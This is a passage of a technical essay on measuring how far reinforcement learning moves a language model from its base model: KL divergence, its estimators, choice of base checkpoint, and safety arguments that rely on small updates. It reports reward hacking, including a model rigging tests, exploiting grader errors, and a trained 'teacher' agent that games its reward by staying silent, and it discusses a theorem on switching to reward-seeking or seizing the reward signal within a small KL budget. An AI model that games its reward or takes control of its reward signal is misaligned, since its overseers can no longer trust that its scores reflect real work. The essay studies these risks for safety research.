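# Measuring how far reinforcement learning moves a language model from its base

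## What is being measured and why it matters to safety arguments

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that developers set by training it in stages. In pretraining, the network predicts each next token in trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code, and after each prediction an optimizer adjusts the weights to make the correct token more probable. The resulting pretrained model predicts text well but is not yet a good assistant. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to imitate responses written by people or other models, using the same kind of prediction on a far smaller dataset.

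Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own responses rather than on examples to copy. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a scoring procedure grades each one, and the optimizer raises the probability of the responses that scored well and lowers it for the rest. This is called a policy-gradient method. The policy is the model, viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, and the gradient is the direction in which small changes to the weights raise the expected score fastest. GRPO, a common version, compares each response's score with the average for the same prompt, so a correct answer counts for more on a problem the model usually fails than on an easy one.

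In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the score comes from an automatic check, such as a matching final answer in mathematics or a unit test that passes. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) writes the goal that all variants share as

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x, y)\,]$$

where x is a prompt, y a response sampled from the model with weights θ, and r the reward. Nothing in this expression refers to the model that training started from. Many developers therefore add a KL penalty. They keep a frozen copy of an earlier model and subtract from the reward an amount that grows with the KL divergence between the two, a number that is zero when both give every response the same probability and rises as the trained model comes to favor responses the frozen copy would rarely produce.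 A coefficient sets how heavily the penalty weighs. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the original controller raised the coefficient whenever the divergence overshot a target and lowered it when the divergence fell short, while the open training library open-instruct now fixes it at 0.05. In RLVR the penalty is optional.

### The small-update argument

Some safety arguments depend on RL leaving most of the earlier model in place. Written out, the reasoning goes like this:

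1. RL changes the pretrained model only a little.
2. A model's dispositions, its stable tendencies to deceive, to cheat on tasks, to refuse harmful requests and so on, come mainly from pretraining.
3. Therefore the RL model keeps most of its earlier dispositions, and evidence about the earlier model carries over to it.

The first premise, that RL moves the model "only a little", is neither true nor false until someone specifies what is being measured. The step to the conclusion also depends, less obviously, on the choice of measure. Suppose RL barely moves the weights. The conclusion follows only if a model whose weights have barely moved must also have nearly the same dispositions, which is a further claim about the measure.

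*The persona selection model*, a 2026 post from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the fullest case for the second premise. It argues that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, and that post-training (SFT and RL together) selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. As one piece of evidence, when researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning for it with words about hiding a secret goal, the model filled in the goal of making paperclips, a stock motive in stories about AI takeover. It is hard to see what in post-training would have rewarded that. The post also describes the extent to which post-training only draws out what was already there as "very poorly understood", and predicts that this support for the theory will weaken as developers scale up RL. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models*, a short 2026 essay, argues that weak RL may look like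 a choice among characters, but that strong RL can make written reasoning less readable and less faithful, which no choice among human-like characters would explain. It raises the questions of where the transition lies and how anyone could measure it.

Direct evidence on whether earlier dispositions survive later training is mixed. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) compared Gemma-4-26B-A4B models that differed in mid-training, a stage of further next-token prediction between pretraining and post-training. One had trained on a charter of conduct. After SFT, the models behaved very differently from one another. After RL without written reasoning, they all behaved roughly the same, choosing profit by a small majority, and the charter model differed from its control by only 8%. When the models reasoned in writing first, the charter had a moderate effect before RL, and 256 steps of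 RL reduced it only slightly. The effects of the same earlier training can therefore mostly disappear or mostly persist, depending on how the later stage is run.

Developers already use evidence about one model to support safety claims about another that is supposed to be close to it. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 and lists among its general claims that any model trained under the company's current practices is relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of its own. Anthropic's report also has an appendix on the model's continuity with past models, which compares it with earlier models in the series rather than with a pretrained checkpoint.

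### Few bits per rollout

One reason to expect RL to change a model little is that it is on-policy, meaning that it trains on responses the model has just produced. It can therefore reinforce only what the model already does at least occasionally. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2026) found that among the many policies that solve a new task, on-policy RL is biased toward those with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model, whereas SFT can end up arbitrarily far from it.

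Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that a model gets 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training from RL than from pretraining. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits of information, which is the most a model can learn from each token of pretraining. This falls to about 3 bits once the model predicts well, because each new token is less of a surprise. In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, the model gets at most one bit per rollout, which is a complete attempt at the task. It gets the full bit only when it succeeds half the time; at a 90% success rate the average is under half a bit. With rollouts of more than 10,000 tokens, this comes to less than one bit per 10,000 tokens, and on long agentic tasks perhaps one bit per million.

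These are upper limits on what a model could learn, as Ord says, and a model may learn less in either kind of training. Graded rewards would raise the limit for RL. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured how much information was actually stored. It trained small add-ons to Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on the same 2,000 prompts, by SFT and by GRPO, and checked how much better each add-on compressed the answers it had trained on than comparable answers it had not seen. At equal accuracy, SFT had stored about 193 bits about its particular examples and GRPO about 57. The gap is in the direction Ord's argument would suggest, but it is only about a factor of three and comes from a very small model. The measurement also excludes whatever the model learned about doing the task in general.

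That omission matters because the main reply to the information argument is that a few bits can have a large effect if they are relevant to the task. Most of what pretraining teaches about the next token is irrelevant to any given task, whereas a reward carries information only about the task. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example. They used RL to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, adjusting only 13 parameters (26 bytes). Accuracy rose from 76% to 91%, compared with 83% for SFT on the same 13 parameters. Their explanation is that over many samples the features of a response that correlate with reward add up and the others cancel, whereas a demonstration doesn't show which of its tokens matter, so SFT has to store them all.

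The 15-point gain may overstate the method's effect, because the paper lists the same untrained model at 88.2% on GSM8K for a second training set-up, which leaves much less to gain. But in that set-up, training 13 numbers still raised the model's score on the harder AMC23 competition problems from 30.0% to 54.5%, so the effect does not depend on one baseline.

The limited information RL supplies is a decent reason to doubt that it teaches a model a large body of new knowledge, but it puts no useful limit on how far RL can shift what the model tends to do. This is a concern for safety because a disposition may take very few bits to change, while a fact about a minor town also takes some bits to store and has almost no bearing on behavior. For example, raising the probability of one kind of response from one in a thousand to one in two takes about nine bits of selection. If that response is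 to rig the test when the real task is hard, the pretrained model already has everything it needs to carry it out.

### Staying close to a known model

Developers can also use a KL penalty to keep the distance small on purpose, and some alignment researchers have argued that a good deal of safety depends on this. If the starting model is known to behave tolerably, the penalty makes the optimizer less likely to find bizarre outputs that happen to score well. This resembles quantilization, an older proposal for restricting a powerful optimizer to actions that a trusted source might plausibly have taken. On this view, a small divergence from a known-good base is itself a safety property, and it required almost no extra work because developers had adopted the penalty largely to keep the text coherent.

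An obvious objection is that the KL penalty mostly works at the scale of sentences. It keeps a model from drifting into gibberish, but it does much less to constrain a plan that unfolds over pages. A model can hack its reward while every sentence it writes is ordinary English, including the one concluding that the grader is easy to fool. The objection seems right, but it doesn't establish how much misbehavior fits within a given KL budget. That has to be calculated and tested, because intuition is a poor guide to it.

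In practice, developers can also leave the penalty out, as Morris and colleagues did on GSM8K, or set it very low, as they did with a coefficient of 0.001 on a harder dataset. Developers can also train in several rounds, each time measuring the penalty from the model that the previous round produced. Each round then stays close to its own starting point while the model moves steadily away from the first one.

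### Which checkpoint is the base

The measured distance depends on which model is taken as the base, a choice that many discussions of distance pass over. In the simplest case, the base is the pretrained network. But developers now commonly add mid-training before RL. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), this stage typically uses 100 to 500 billion tokens, heavy in mathematics and code, to prepare the model for RL by instilling habits such as checking its work and backtracking. RL may also start from an instruction-tuned model, which has been through SFT and often some RL already. Morris and colleagues call Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct their "base model", so their 13 numbers measure the distance from a finished assistant, not from the pretrained network.

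The choice of base checkpoint can greatly change the measured distance. *PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) followed models through pretraining, mid-training and RL. In Granite-3.3, an 8-billion-parameter model from IBM, mid-training changed the weights by 0.175 relative to their size and RL changed them by 0.0003, about 580 times less. In Nemotron-H the ratio was about 370. The RL model is therefore very close to the mid-trained checkpoint but far from the pretrained one, and nearly all of that distance arose before RL began. Mid-training also reshaped the models' internal representations, which RL left almost unchanged.

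Test scores are less clear-cut. The table shows the share of sampled answers that Runwal and colleagues report as correct on 200 held-out problems from MATH500, a set of competition-style mathematics questions. It also shows the change in score from each possible base to the RL model, calculated from those figures.

| Model | Pretrained | Mid-trained | After RL | Change from pretrained | Change from mid-trained |
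|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3 | 16.9% | 75.5% | 79.5% | +62.6 points | +4.0 points |
| LLaMA-3.1 | 2.6% | 43.1% | 64.6% | +62.0 points | +21.5 points |
| Nemotron-H | 66.6% | 61.6% | 83.0% | +16.4 points | +21.4 points |

For Granite-3.3, the change looks very large or small depending on which base is used. For Nemotron-H, measuring from the later checkpoint gives the larger change, because mid-training had lowered the score and RL then raised it above its earlier level.

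The right base depends on which evidence about an earlier model a safety argument applies to the final one. If the argument relies on pretraining supplying human-like characters, the distance must be measured from the pretrained model and include all later training. If it relies on a particular assistant having passed its safety tests, the distance must be measured from that assistant. A short distance from the mid-trained checkpoint does not show that the final model kept the pretrained model's dispositions, because it leaves out the changes made during mid-training.

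### What a useful measure would do

A measure that could support the small-update argument has to be comparable across training methods, because "RL changes the model little" usually means little compared with SFT or mid-training. The number of trained parameters is not comparable in this way, since training 13 parameters improved accuracy much more with RL than with SFT.

A report of how far a model has moved from its base should state which prompts were used. Measures based on outputs or activations are averages over a set of inputs, and a model can change a lot on one set and hardly at all on another. *The persona selection model* reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as a field in a programming notebook's metadata and continued from there, much as a pretrained model would. On inputs like that,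 the distance from pretraining would look small, and it would be a mistake to report it as the distance for the assistant people talk to.

Above all, the measure should change when a model's dispositions change and stay fairly stable when they don't. A change in answer format can shift a model's outputs a lot without affecting anything that matters to a safety argument. Conversely, similar weight changes can accompany very different abilities. Runwal and colleagues found that RL changed the weights by almost the same amount whether it started from the pretrained Granite-3.3 or the mid-trained one (0.0004 against 0.0003), yet the resulting abilities differed drastically. That result concerns mathematics, science and code, and weight change might track dispositions better or worse than it tracks those abilities. Testing whether any measure tracks dispositions requires training models whose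 dispositions demonstrably change and checking which measures change with them.

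## KL divergence: definition, direction and estimation

Developers already use KL divergence to penalize or monitor RL training, so it is the obvious first choice of distance for the small-update argument. But a KL figure is hard to interpret without knowing its direction, the estimation method and the response length.

### From one token to a whole response

Suppose a model must choose between two tokens, A and B. The base model gives each a probability of 0.5, and after RL the probabilities are 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. For each token, take the logarithm of the RL probability divided by the base probability. This log ratio is log(0.8/0.5) = 0.470 for A and log(0.2/0.5) = −0.916 for B. The reverse KL is the average log ratio, weighted by how often the RL model produces each token:

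$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{RL}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}) = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{RL}}(v)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(v)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v)} = 0.8(0.470) + 0.2(-0.916) \approx 0.193$$

Here v runs over the possible tokens. The logarithms are natural, so the result is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

For a whole response, a model's probability is the product of its probabilities for each token given the text before it. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the log ratio of a response is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens. Averaging over responses from the RL model then turns each token's log ratio into the KL at that position. The result, as Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, write it, is that the response KL is the expected sum of the per-token KLs:

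$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{response}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{RL}}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{RL}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

where x is the prompt, T the number of tokens in the response and y<sub>&lt;t</sub> the tokens before position t.

The expectation is over text generated by the RL model, so a difference between the models at a later token is weighted by how often the RL model generates the text leading up to it. Suppose the response in the example has a second token, where the two models differ by the same 0.193 nats after an A but agree completely after a B. The RL model generates A first 80% of the time, so the KL for the whole response is 0.193 + 0.8 × 0.193, or about 0.347 nats.

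### Forward and reverse KL

Forward KL swaps the two models. It averages the log of the ratio of base probability to RL probability, weighted by how often the base model produces each token. In the one-token example this gives 0.5 log(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.2), or about 0.223 nats. Forward KL is larger than reverse KL here, but it is not always. In the two-token version the base model writes A first only half the time, so the forward KL is 0.223 + 0.5 × 0.223 = 0.335, slightly less than the reverse.

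Reverse KL is large when the RL model often produces something to which the base model gave very low probability, and forward KL is large when the RL model has nearly stopped producing something the base model produced often. If RL removed token B completely, the reverse KL would be only 0.693 nats, while the forward KL would be infinite. Reverse KL is therefore the first measure to check for new misbehavior, and forward KL is worth checking too when the concern is a lost behavior, such as refusing harmful requests.

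In *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert uses the standard labels "mass-covering" for forward KL and "mode-seeking" for reverse KL. He describes SFT as minimizing a forward KL and penalized RL as minimizing a reverse KL. These divergences compare the model with its training target, so they don't measure how far either method moves the model from its base.

KL is not a metric in the mathematical sense because its value depends on the direction. It also breaks the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. Suppose the model in the example had started at (0.2, 0.8), and an earlier round of training had moved it to (0.5, 0.5). The reverse KL is 0.223 nats for the first round and 0.193 for the second, a total of 0.416, but the reverse KL from start to finish is 0.832, twice as much. Developers who train in several rounds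 and report a small KL for each can't add those figures to get an upper bound on the total.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) give a starker case in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*. A trusted person never takes some action, but a base model trained to imitate that person gives it a probability of 1%. KL(person‖base) is then only about 0.01 nats. If an RL model is identical to the base, KL(RL‖base) is zero but KL(RL‖person) is infinite, so a small KL from a base model that imitates people well doesn't guarantee a small KL from those people.

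### Three estimators

A computer can calculate the KL for one token exactly by adding up over the vocabulary, but it can't add up over every possible response. Developers instead sample responses from the RL model and score them under both models. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, described three ways to turn those scores into an estimate of reverse KL. With r as the base probability of the sampled token divided by its RL probability, they are

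$$k_1 = -\log r, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log r)^2, \qquad k_3 = (r - 1) - \log r$$

The table applies them to the one-token example, where r is 0.625 for A and 2.5 for B. The true value is 0.193.

| Estimator | Value if the sample is A | Value if the sample is B | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 | 0.555 |
| k2 | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 | 0.124 |
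| k3 | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 | 0.195 |

An estimator is biased if its average differs from the true value, and its variance measures how much it varies from sample to sample. k1 is unbiased but has high variance, and single samples can be negative even though the true KL never is. With 100 samples, its typical error is about 0.055, more than a quarter of the quantity it estimates. k2 has lower variance but is biased, so with more samples it converges to the wrong value. k3 adds the term r − 1 to k1. This term averages zero over samples from the RL model and tends to be high when k1 is low, so it reduces variance without adding bias.

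Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions. When the true KL was 0.005 nats, k2 was off by only 0.2%. The standard deviation was 20 times the true value for k1, and 1.42 times for both k2 and k3. When the true KL was 0.5 nats, k2 was 25% too high. So k2 is reasonable for monitoring a small step between successive versions of a model, but poor for measuring how far a long training run has moved it from its base.

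k3 looks like the clear winner in these tests, but for language models it can be much worse than k1. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to write positive film reviews, and sampled 4,000 responses to each of 512 prompts. The true KL was 6.76 nats. Using one sample per prompt, k1 gave 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.16, while k3, computed on whole responses, gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. The trouble came from negative reviews, which the original model wrote readily and the fine-tuned model almost never did. When one turned up, r was enormous. This is an awkward failure for a safety measurement, because k3 becomes least reliable when training has suppressed a behavior the base model had.

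Amini and colleagues propose a better method. It samples responses as usual but calculates the KL exactly at each position, over the full vocabulary, and adds up the results. The estimate is unbiased, can't be negative and needs no extra runs of the model. Its standard deviation in the same test was 0.11.

All of this assumes that the samples come from the RL model. According to PyTorch's documentation for its k3 function, *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, k3 estimates neither direction of KL when the tokens come from any other source. Large training runs often break this assumption slightly. Zhang (2026) explains in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* that the responses come from a checkpoint some steps old, and that the generation software can assign different probabilities from the training software even with identical weights.

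### Estimators as training penalties

An estimator that measures KL correctly can still fail to limit it when used as a penalty in training. Suppose the reward is 1 for token A and 0 for token B. With a reverse KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each base probability by exp(reward/coefficient) and rescales the results to sum to one. A coefficient of 0.72 gives the example's RL probabilities, 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B.

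Whether training ends up there depends on the penalty's gradient. Changing the weights changes the KL by changing both the log ratio of each sampled token and which tokens the model samples. Tang and Munos found that several open-source projects put the KL estimate directly into the loss and differentiate it automatically, which captures only the change in the log ratios.

With k1 in the loss, the penalty's gradient averages to zero, so training would push A toward 100%. With k3 in the loss, the gradient is that of forward KL at each token, and the same coefficient would stop A at about 76% instead of 80%. The biased estimator, k2, gives the correct gradient. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, a 2026 paper, proves that k2's gradient is correct for on-policy samples and combines it with the value of k3. Another correct option is to subtract k1 from the reward without differentiating it.

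In responses longer than one token, each token also affects which tokens follow. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that the gradient of the response KL weights each token by its own log ratio plus those of all later tokens. A penalty computed separately at each position uses only that token's log ratio, so it does not discourage a token with a small log ratio that leads to text where the two models disagree strongly.

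Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested how much these choices matter. They used RL to train Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems, with k1 or k3 placed either in the reward or in the loss:

- k1 in the reward, the only one of the four with an unbiased gradient, trained stably and gave the best models.
- k1 in the loss was unstable at some coefficients for both models.
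- k3 in the reward made training collapse, partly or completely, at every coefficient they tried.
- k3 in the loss, the usual choice in GRPO, was stable but gave weaker models.

At a coefficient of 0.05, Qwen scored 64.0% on MATH500 with k1 in the reward and 61.3% with k3 in the loss. On college biology questions, which were not part of the training, the gap was much wider, at 64.7% against 52.5%. Llama, by contrast, had a larger gap in mathematics than outside it.

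Forward KL from the base also stayed lower with k3 in the loss, as k3's gradient would suggest. Two papers can therefore both report "a KL penalty of 0.05" even though the penalty restrained their models in different ways, so the coefficient is a poor substitute for measuring how far the final model has moved from the base.

Training runs increasingly omit such a penalty. According to Lambert, the developers of GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two large Chinese models, dropped it, and current work on training stability focuses on drift from the checkpoint that generated the samples. A KL curve in a training log may therefore show the distance from a model a few steps old, and that distance can stay tiny throughout a run that ends far from the base.

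### Per-token and per-response figures

A small KL per token can add up to a large KL over a whole response. At an average of 0.01 nats per token, a response of 1,000 tokens has a total KL of 10 nats, so a typical response from the RL model is about 22,000 times more probable under that model than under the base. Cohen and colleagues, who trained models under fixed KL budgets, advise developers to think in terms of the total. That seems right for dispositions, since the behavior of the whole response is usually what matters.

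Long written reasoning makes published KL figures hard to compare. A KL of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 1 nat over a 100-token answer and 300 nats over 30,000 tokens of reasoning. RL can also change how much a model writes. If responses grow from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens while the KL per response rises from 10 to 20 nats, the per-token KL halves, and a reader who sees only the per-token curve would wrongly conclude that the model was moving back toward its base.

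"KL per token" can be averaged in two ways. If one response has 100 tokens and another has 1,900, each with a summed log ratio of 5 nats, dividing the total of 10 nats by all 2,000 tokens gives 0.005 nats per token. Averaging within each response first, and then across the two, gives about 0.026, because the short response counts as much as the long one. For models that use tools, the count should include only tokens the model wrote, as Zhang's does, because counting the text that tools return would dilute the average.

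Tokenization also complicates comparisons across model families. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the example of "2024", which may take from one to four tokens, so two models can produce the same text in different numbers of steps. A usable figure needs to come with the prompts, the base checkpoint, the total KL, the average response length, the direction and the estimator.

### Equal KL does not mean equal optimization

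KL does not measure how hard training has pushed a model toward its reward, because a policy can differ from the base model without any training. Best-of-n sampling, for example, draws n responses from the base model, scores them and keeps the best, without changing any weights. This procedure defines a new policy, whose KL from the base has a simple formula.

Give each response a rank u between 0 and 1, the share of the base model's responses that score below it. A response is the best of n only if the other n − 1 all score lower, so selection multiplies its probability by n·u<sup>n−1</sup>. The average logarithm of that factor over the selected responses is

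$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{best-of-}n} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the base model is about 1.84 nats at n = 16. It grows only with the logarithm of n, so choosing the best of 60,000 responses raises it to just 10 nats.

The formula assumes that no two responses tie. If some do, the true KL is lower. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares the formula with exact values and finds that the true KL levels off as n grows when there are few possible responses. In the two-token example, picking A whenever it appears among 16 samples yields A almost every time, but the KL is only 0.693.

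The classic comparison with RL is now mostly of historical interest for its models, which belonged to the GPT-3 family, but its warning still holds. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for human judgment, the "gold" score. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences, optimized against the proxies by RL or best-of-n, and tracked the gold score. With d as the square root of the reverse KL, the gold score followed

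$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

with α and β fitted separately for each method. Both curves rise and then fall, as the policy begins to exploit errors in the proxy. This is overoptimization. RL needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to damage it. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between methods. Some changes to a policy have nothing to do with the reward and add KL without raising any score, while small, well-aimed changes can alter behavior a great deal for little KL. Within a single method KL was much better behaved: policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold score at almost the same KL.

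*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the RL formula also fits methods that train directly on preference data with no separate reward model, though the earlier warning still applies. Penalizing long answers did not fix overoptimization in these methods and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that if rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, no policy within K nats of the base can raise the average reward by more than σ√(2K), whatever method produced it. Best-of-16 has a KL of about 1.84 nats, where the limit is about 1.92σ, and it gains about 1.77σ on such rewards, which is close to the limit. An RL run can have the same KL with a much smaller gain.

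In experiments, Aouad and colleagues found that the gains from best-of-n followed the same scaling law as the gains from an idealized form of RL that reweights the base model's own responses. They did not train a policy by RL. In theory, the idealized form gets the highest possible proxy score for its KL, so the extra KL in Gao and colleagues' runs probably came from the training process rather than from the goal of maximizing reward. Most of those runs had no KL penalty. Adding one raised the proxy score at a given KL but did not measurably improve the gold score.

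For the small-update argument, a KL figure therefore puts an upper limit on how much reward-seeking could have taken place, but is little guide to the actual amount. If the outputs of an RL model and an SFT model are both 5 nats from the same base, the models' dispositions may still have changed by very different amounts.

### Jensen-Shannon divergence

Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids some of KL's awkward properties. It compares each model with the average of the two, M, and then averages the results:

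$$\mathrm{JS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{RL}} \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{base}} \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(\pi_{\text{RL}} + \pi_{\text{base}})$$

In the example, the average of the two distributions, M, is (0.65, 0.35), and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is about 0.051 nats. This divergence is the same in both directions and never exceeds log 2, about 0.693, which it reaches when the two models have no outputs in common. If RL removed token B completely, it would be 0.216 nats, while forward KL would be infinite. The square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence obeys the triangle inequality, so adding up the square roots for each round of training gives an upper bound on the square root between the first and last models.

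The upper limit makes Jensen-Shannon divergence less useful for long responses. It measures how much information one sample gives about which of the two models wrote it, and over a long response even small differences at each token are usually enough to identify the model. Two RL models with KL divergences of 10 and 300 nats from their base could therefore both score close to the limit of 0.693. Jensen-Shannon divergence also doesn't break down into a sum over tokens as KL does, so it works best for comparing next-token probabilities at individual positions.

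## How much behavior can change within a small KL budget

A KL budget is an upper limit on how far training may move a policy from its base model, usually measured in total nats per response or conversation. Cohen and colleagues studied what such a limit prevents when the base model is an imitator, trained to predict what trusted people would do. They found that an optimizer can sometimes change its behavior for the rest of a long interaction by using some of the budget on one unlikely step near the start.

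### A one-time cost for switching

Many different rules would have produced the human behavior an imitator has seen. An ideal Bayesian imitator gives each of these rules a weight and predicts with the weighted average. Cohen and colleagues study a version called Solomonoff induction, in which the rules are all possible computer programs. Each extra bit of length halves a program's starting weight, so simple rules get most of the weight.

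Now take any program that fits the record and add an instruction: when event E first happens, stop imitating people and pursue the reward. If the addition takes Δ bits, the new program starts with 2<sup>−Δ</sup> of the original's weight. Until E happens, both programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data can lower that ratio. When E does happen, at least 2<sup>−Δ</sup> of the imitator's prediction goes to reward-seeking. An RL policy that switches to reward-seeking completely is then at most 2<sup>Δ</sup> times more likely than the imitator to produce its own actions, however long it continues. Its KL from the imitator is therefore at most Δ bits, or 0.693Δ nats, where

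$$\Delta = K(E) + K(U) + K(v\xi) + d$$

K is the length of the shortest program that describes something, U is the reward function, and d is a small constant for the planning code. The remaining term covers a number the planner needs, the target score v multiplied by the probability ξ that the imitator gave to the history so far. Theorem 1 states that for any target below the best achievable score, some policy beats it within this KL budget. If Δ were 100 bits, the budget would be about 69 nats, or only 0.00007 nats per token over a million tokens.

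More data on the trusted people barely helps. The simplest event that has yet to occur becomes more complex as data accumulates, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The agent can also imitate people faithfully until something new happens, using almost none of its KL budget before then.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions. No one can build the imitator, because Solomonoff induction is not computable, and the event must be both new and simple to describe. The theorem also shows only that a low-KL policy with near-maximal reward exists, not that RL would find it. The result is worrying only if near-maximal reward is bad, as it would be if the surest way to get it were to take control of the reward signal. In 2025, Cohen and colleagues called the systems of the time "too weak to exhibit this theorized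 failure precisely", although current models are much stronger.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested whether any of this happens in practice by training an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model, played the student and also served as the agent's base model. A small classifier rated how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5.

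An ordinary KL penalty was hard to tune. Once the agent found a rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. The researchers therefore built a KL limit into the network, of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each silent exchange earned a reward of 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more exchanges into the conversation. With 10 nats, it used nearly its whole budget trying to force silence and had moderate success, but could not do so reliably.

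Most of the KL divergence came from the first few replies, because the base model tends to continue patterns in its context. Suppose it gives the first empty reply a probability of 1 in 1,000, the second 1 in 5, and each later one 9 in 10. Twenty empty replies in a row then add 6.9 + 1.6 + 18 × 0.105, or about 10.4 nats. If every empty reply stayed as unlikely as the first, they would add 138 nats.

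This also explains why empty replies didn't become less frequent when the researchers doubled the conversation to 512 tokens without raising the total KL budget, which halved the KL available per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, compared pairs of transcripts and usually rated the less optimized teacher higher. It rated the base model's teacher better than the 10-nat teacher in 84.7% of pairs and better than the 20-nat teacher in 88.7%. It also rated the base model's teacher more complex or unpredictable than the 20-nat teacher in 96% of pairs.

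Cohen and colleagues then ask whether the habit came from the people who wrote Mixtral's training text. A 10-nat budget would be enough to produce behavior that appears in about one real conversation in 22,000, since e<sup>10</sup> is about 22,026. They doubt that teachers repeatedly answer remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence even that often. They conclude that the agent is probably more than 10 nats from real teachers, and that the base model gives simple behavior more probability than people do. This is a guess about the training data, and web pages with missing text could make silent teachers more common than they assume.

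The experiment supports the idea that an optimizer can redirect a base model toward a simple pattern with little KL divergence, but it does not support the theory's further claim that strategies with near-maximal reward are generally simple. Silence happened to be both simple and rewarding here, and a complicated deception might require a much larger KL divergence.

### Changing the base instead of the distance

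Despite these results, Cohen and colleagues prefer KL to total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. A total variation limit of 0.01 lets a policy take an action 1% of the time even if the base never would. They prove that under such a limit, only actions that maximize the reward become more likely, even when the base is a perfect copy of a trusted person. Any finite KL limit rules out actions that are impossible under the base, because giving them any probability would make the KL divergence infinite.

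The proposed remedy keeps KL but replaces the imitator with a pessimistic one. The pessimistic imitator uses several plausible explanations of how the trusted person behaves, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If three explanations give an action probabilities of 0, 0.2 and 0.3, the pessimistic imitator gives it 0. Its probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the agent asks a person for help. As long as one of the explanations is correct, a policy within a given KL budget of this imitator is also within that budget of the trusted person.

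No one yet knows how to compute a good approximation. An ensemble of models might be a start, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse one where a catastrophe is possible. In a LessWrong discussion of their paper, one commenter objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. Another argued that rewards extend further than examples of behavior, since a person can recognize a cure for malaria without knowing how to find one. These are good objections to the remedy, though they don't weaken the theorem, and Cohen and colleagues concede that staying close to human behavior could limit superhuman performance.

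### Small differences that accumulate

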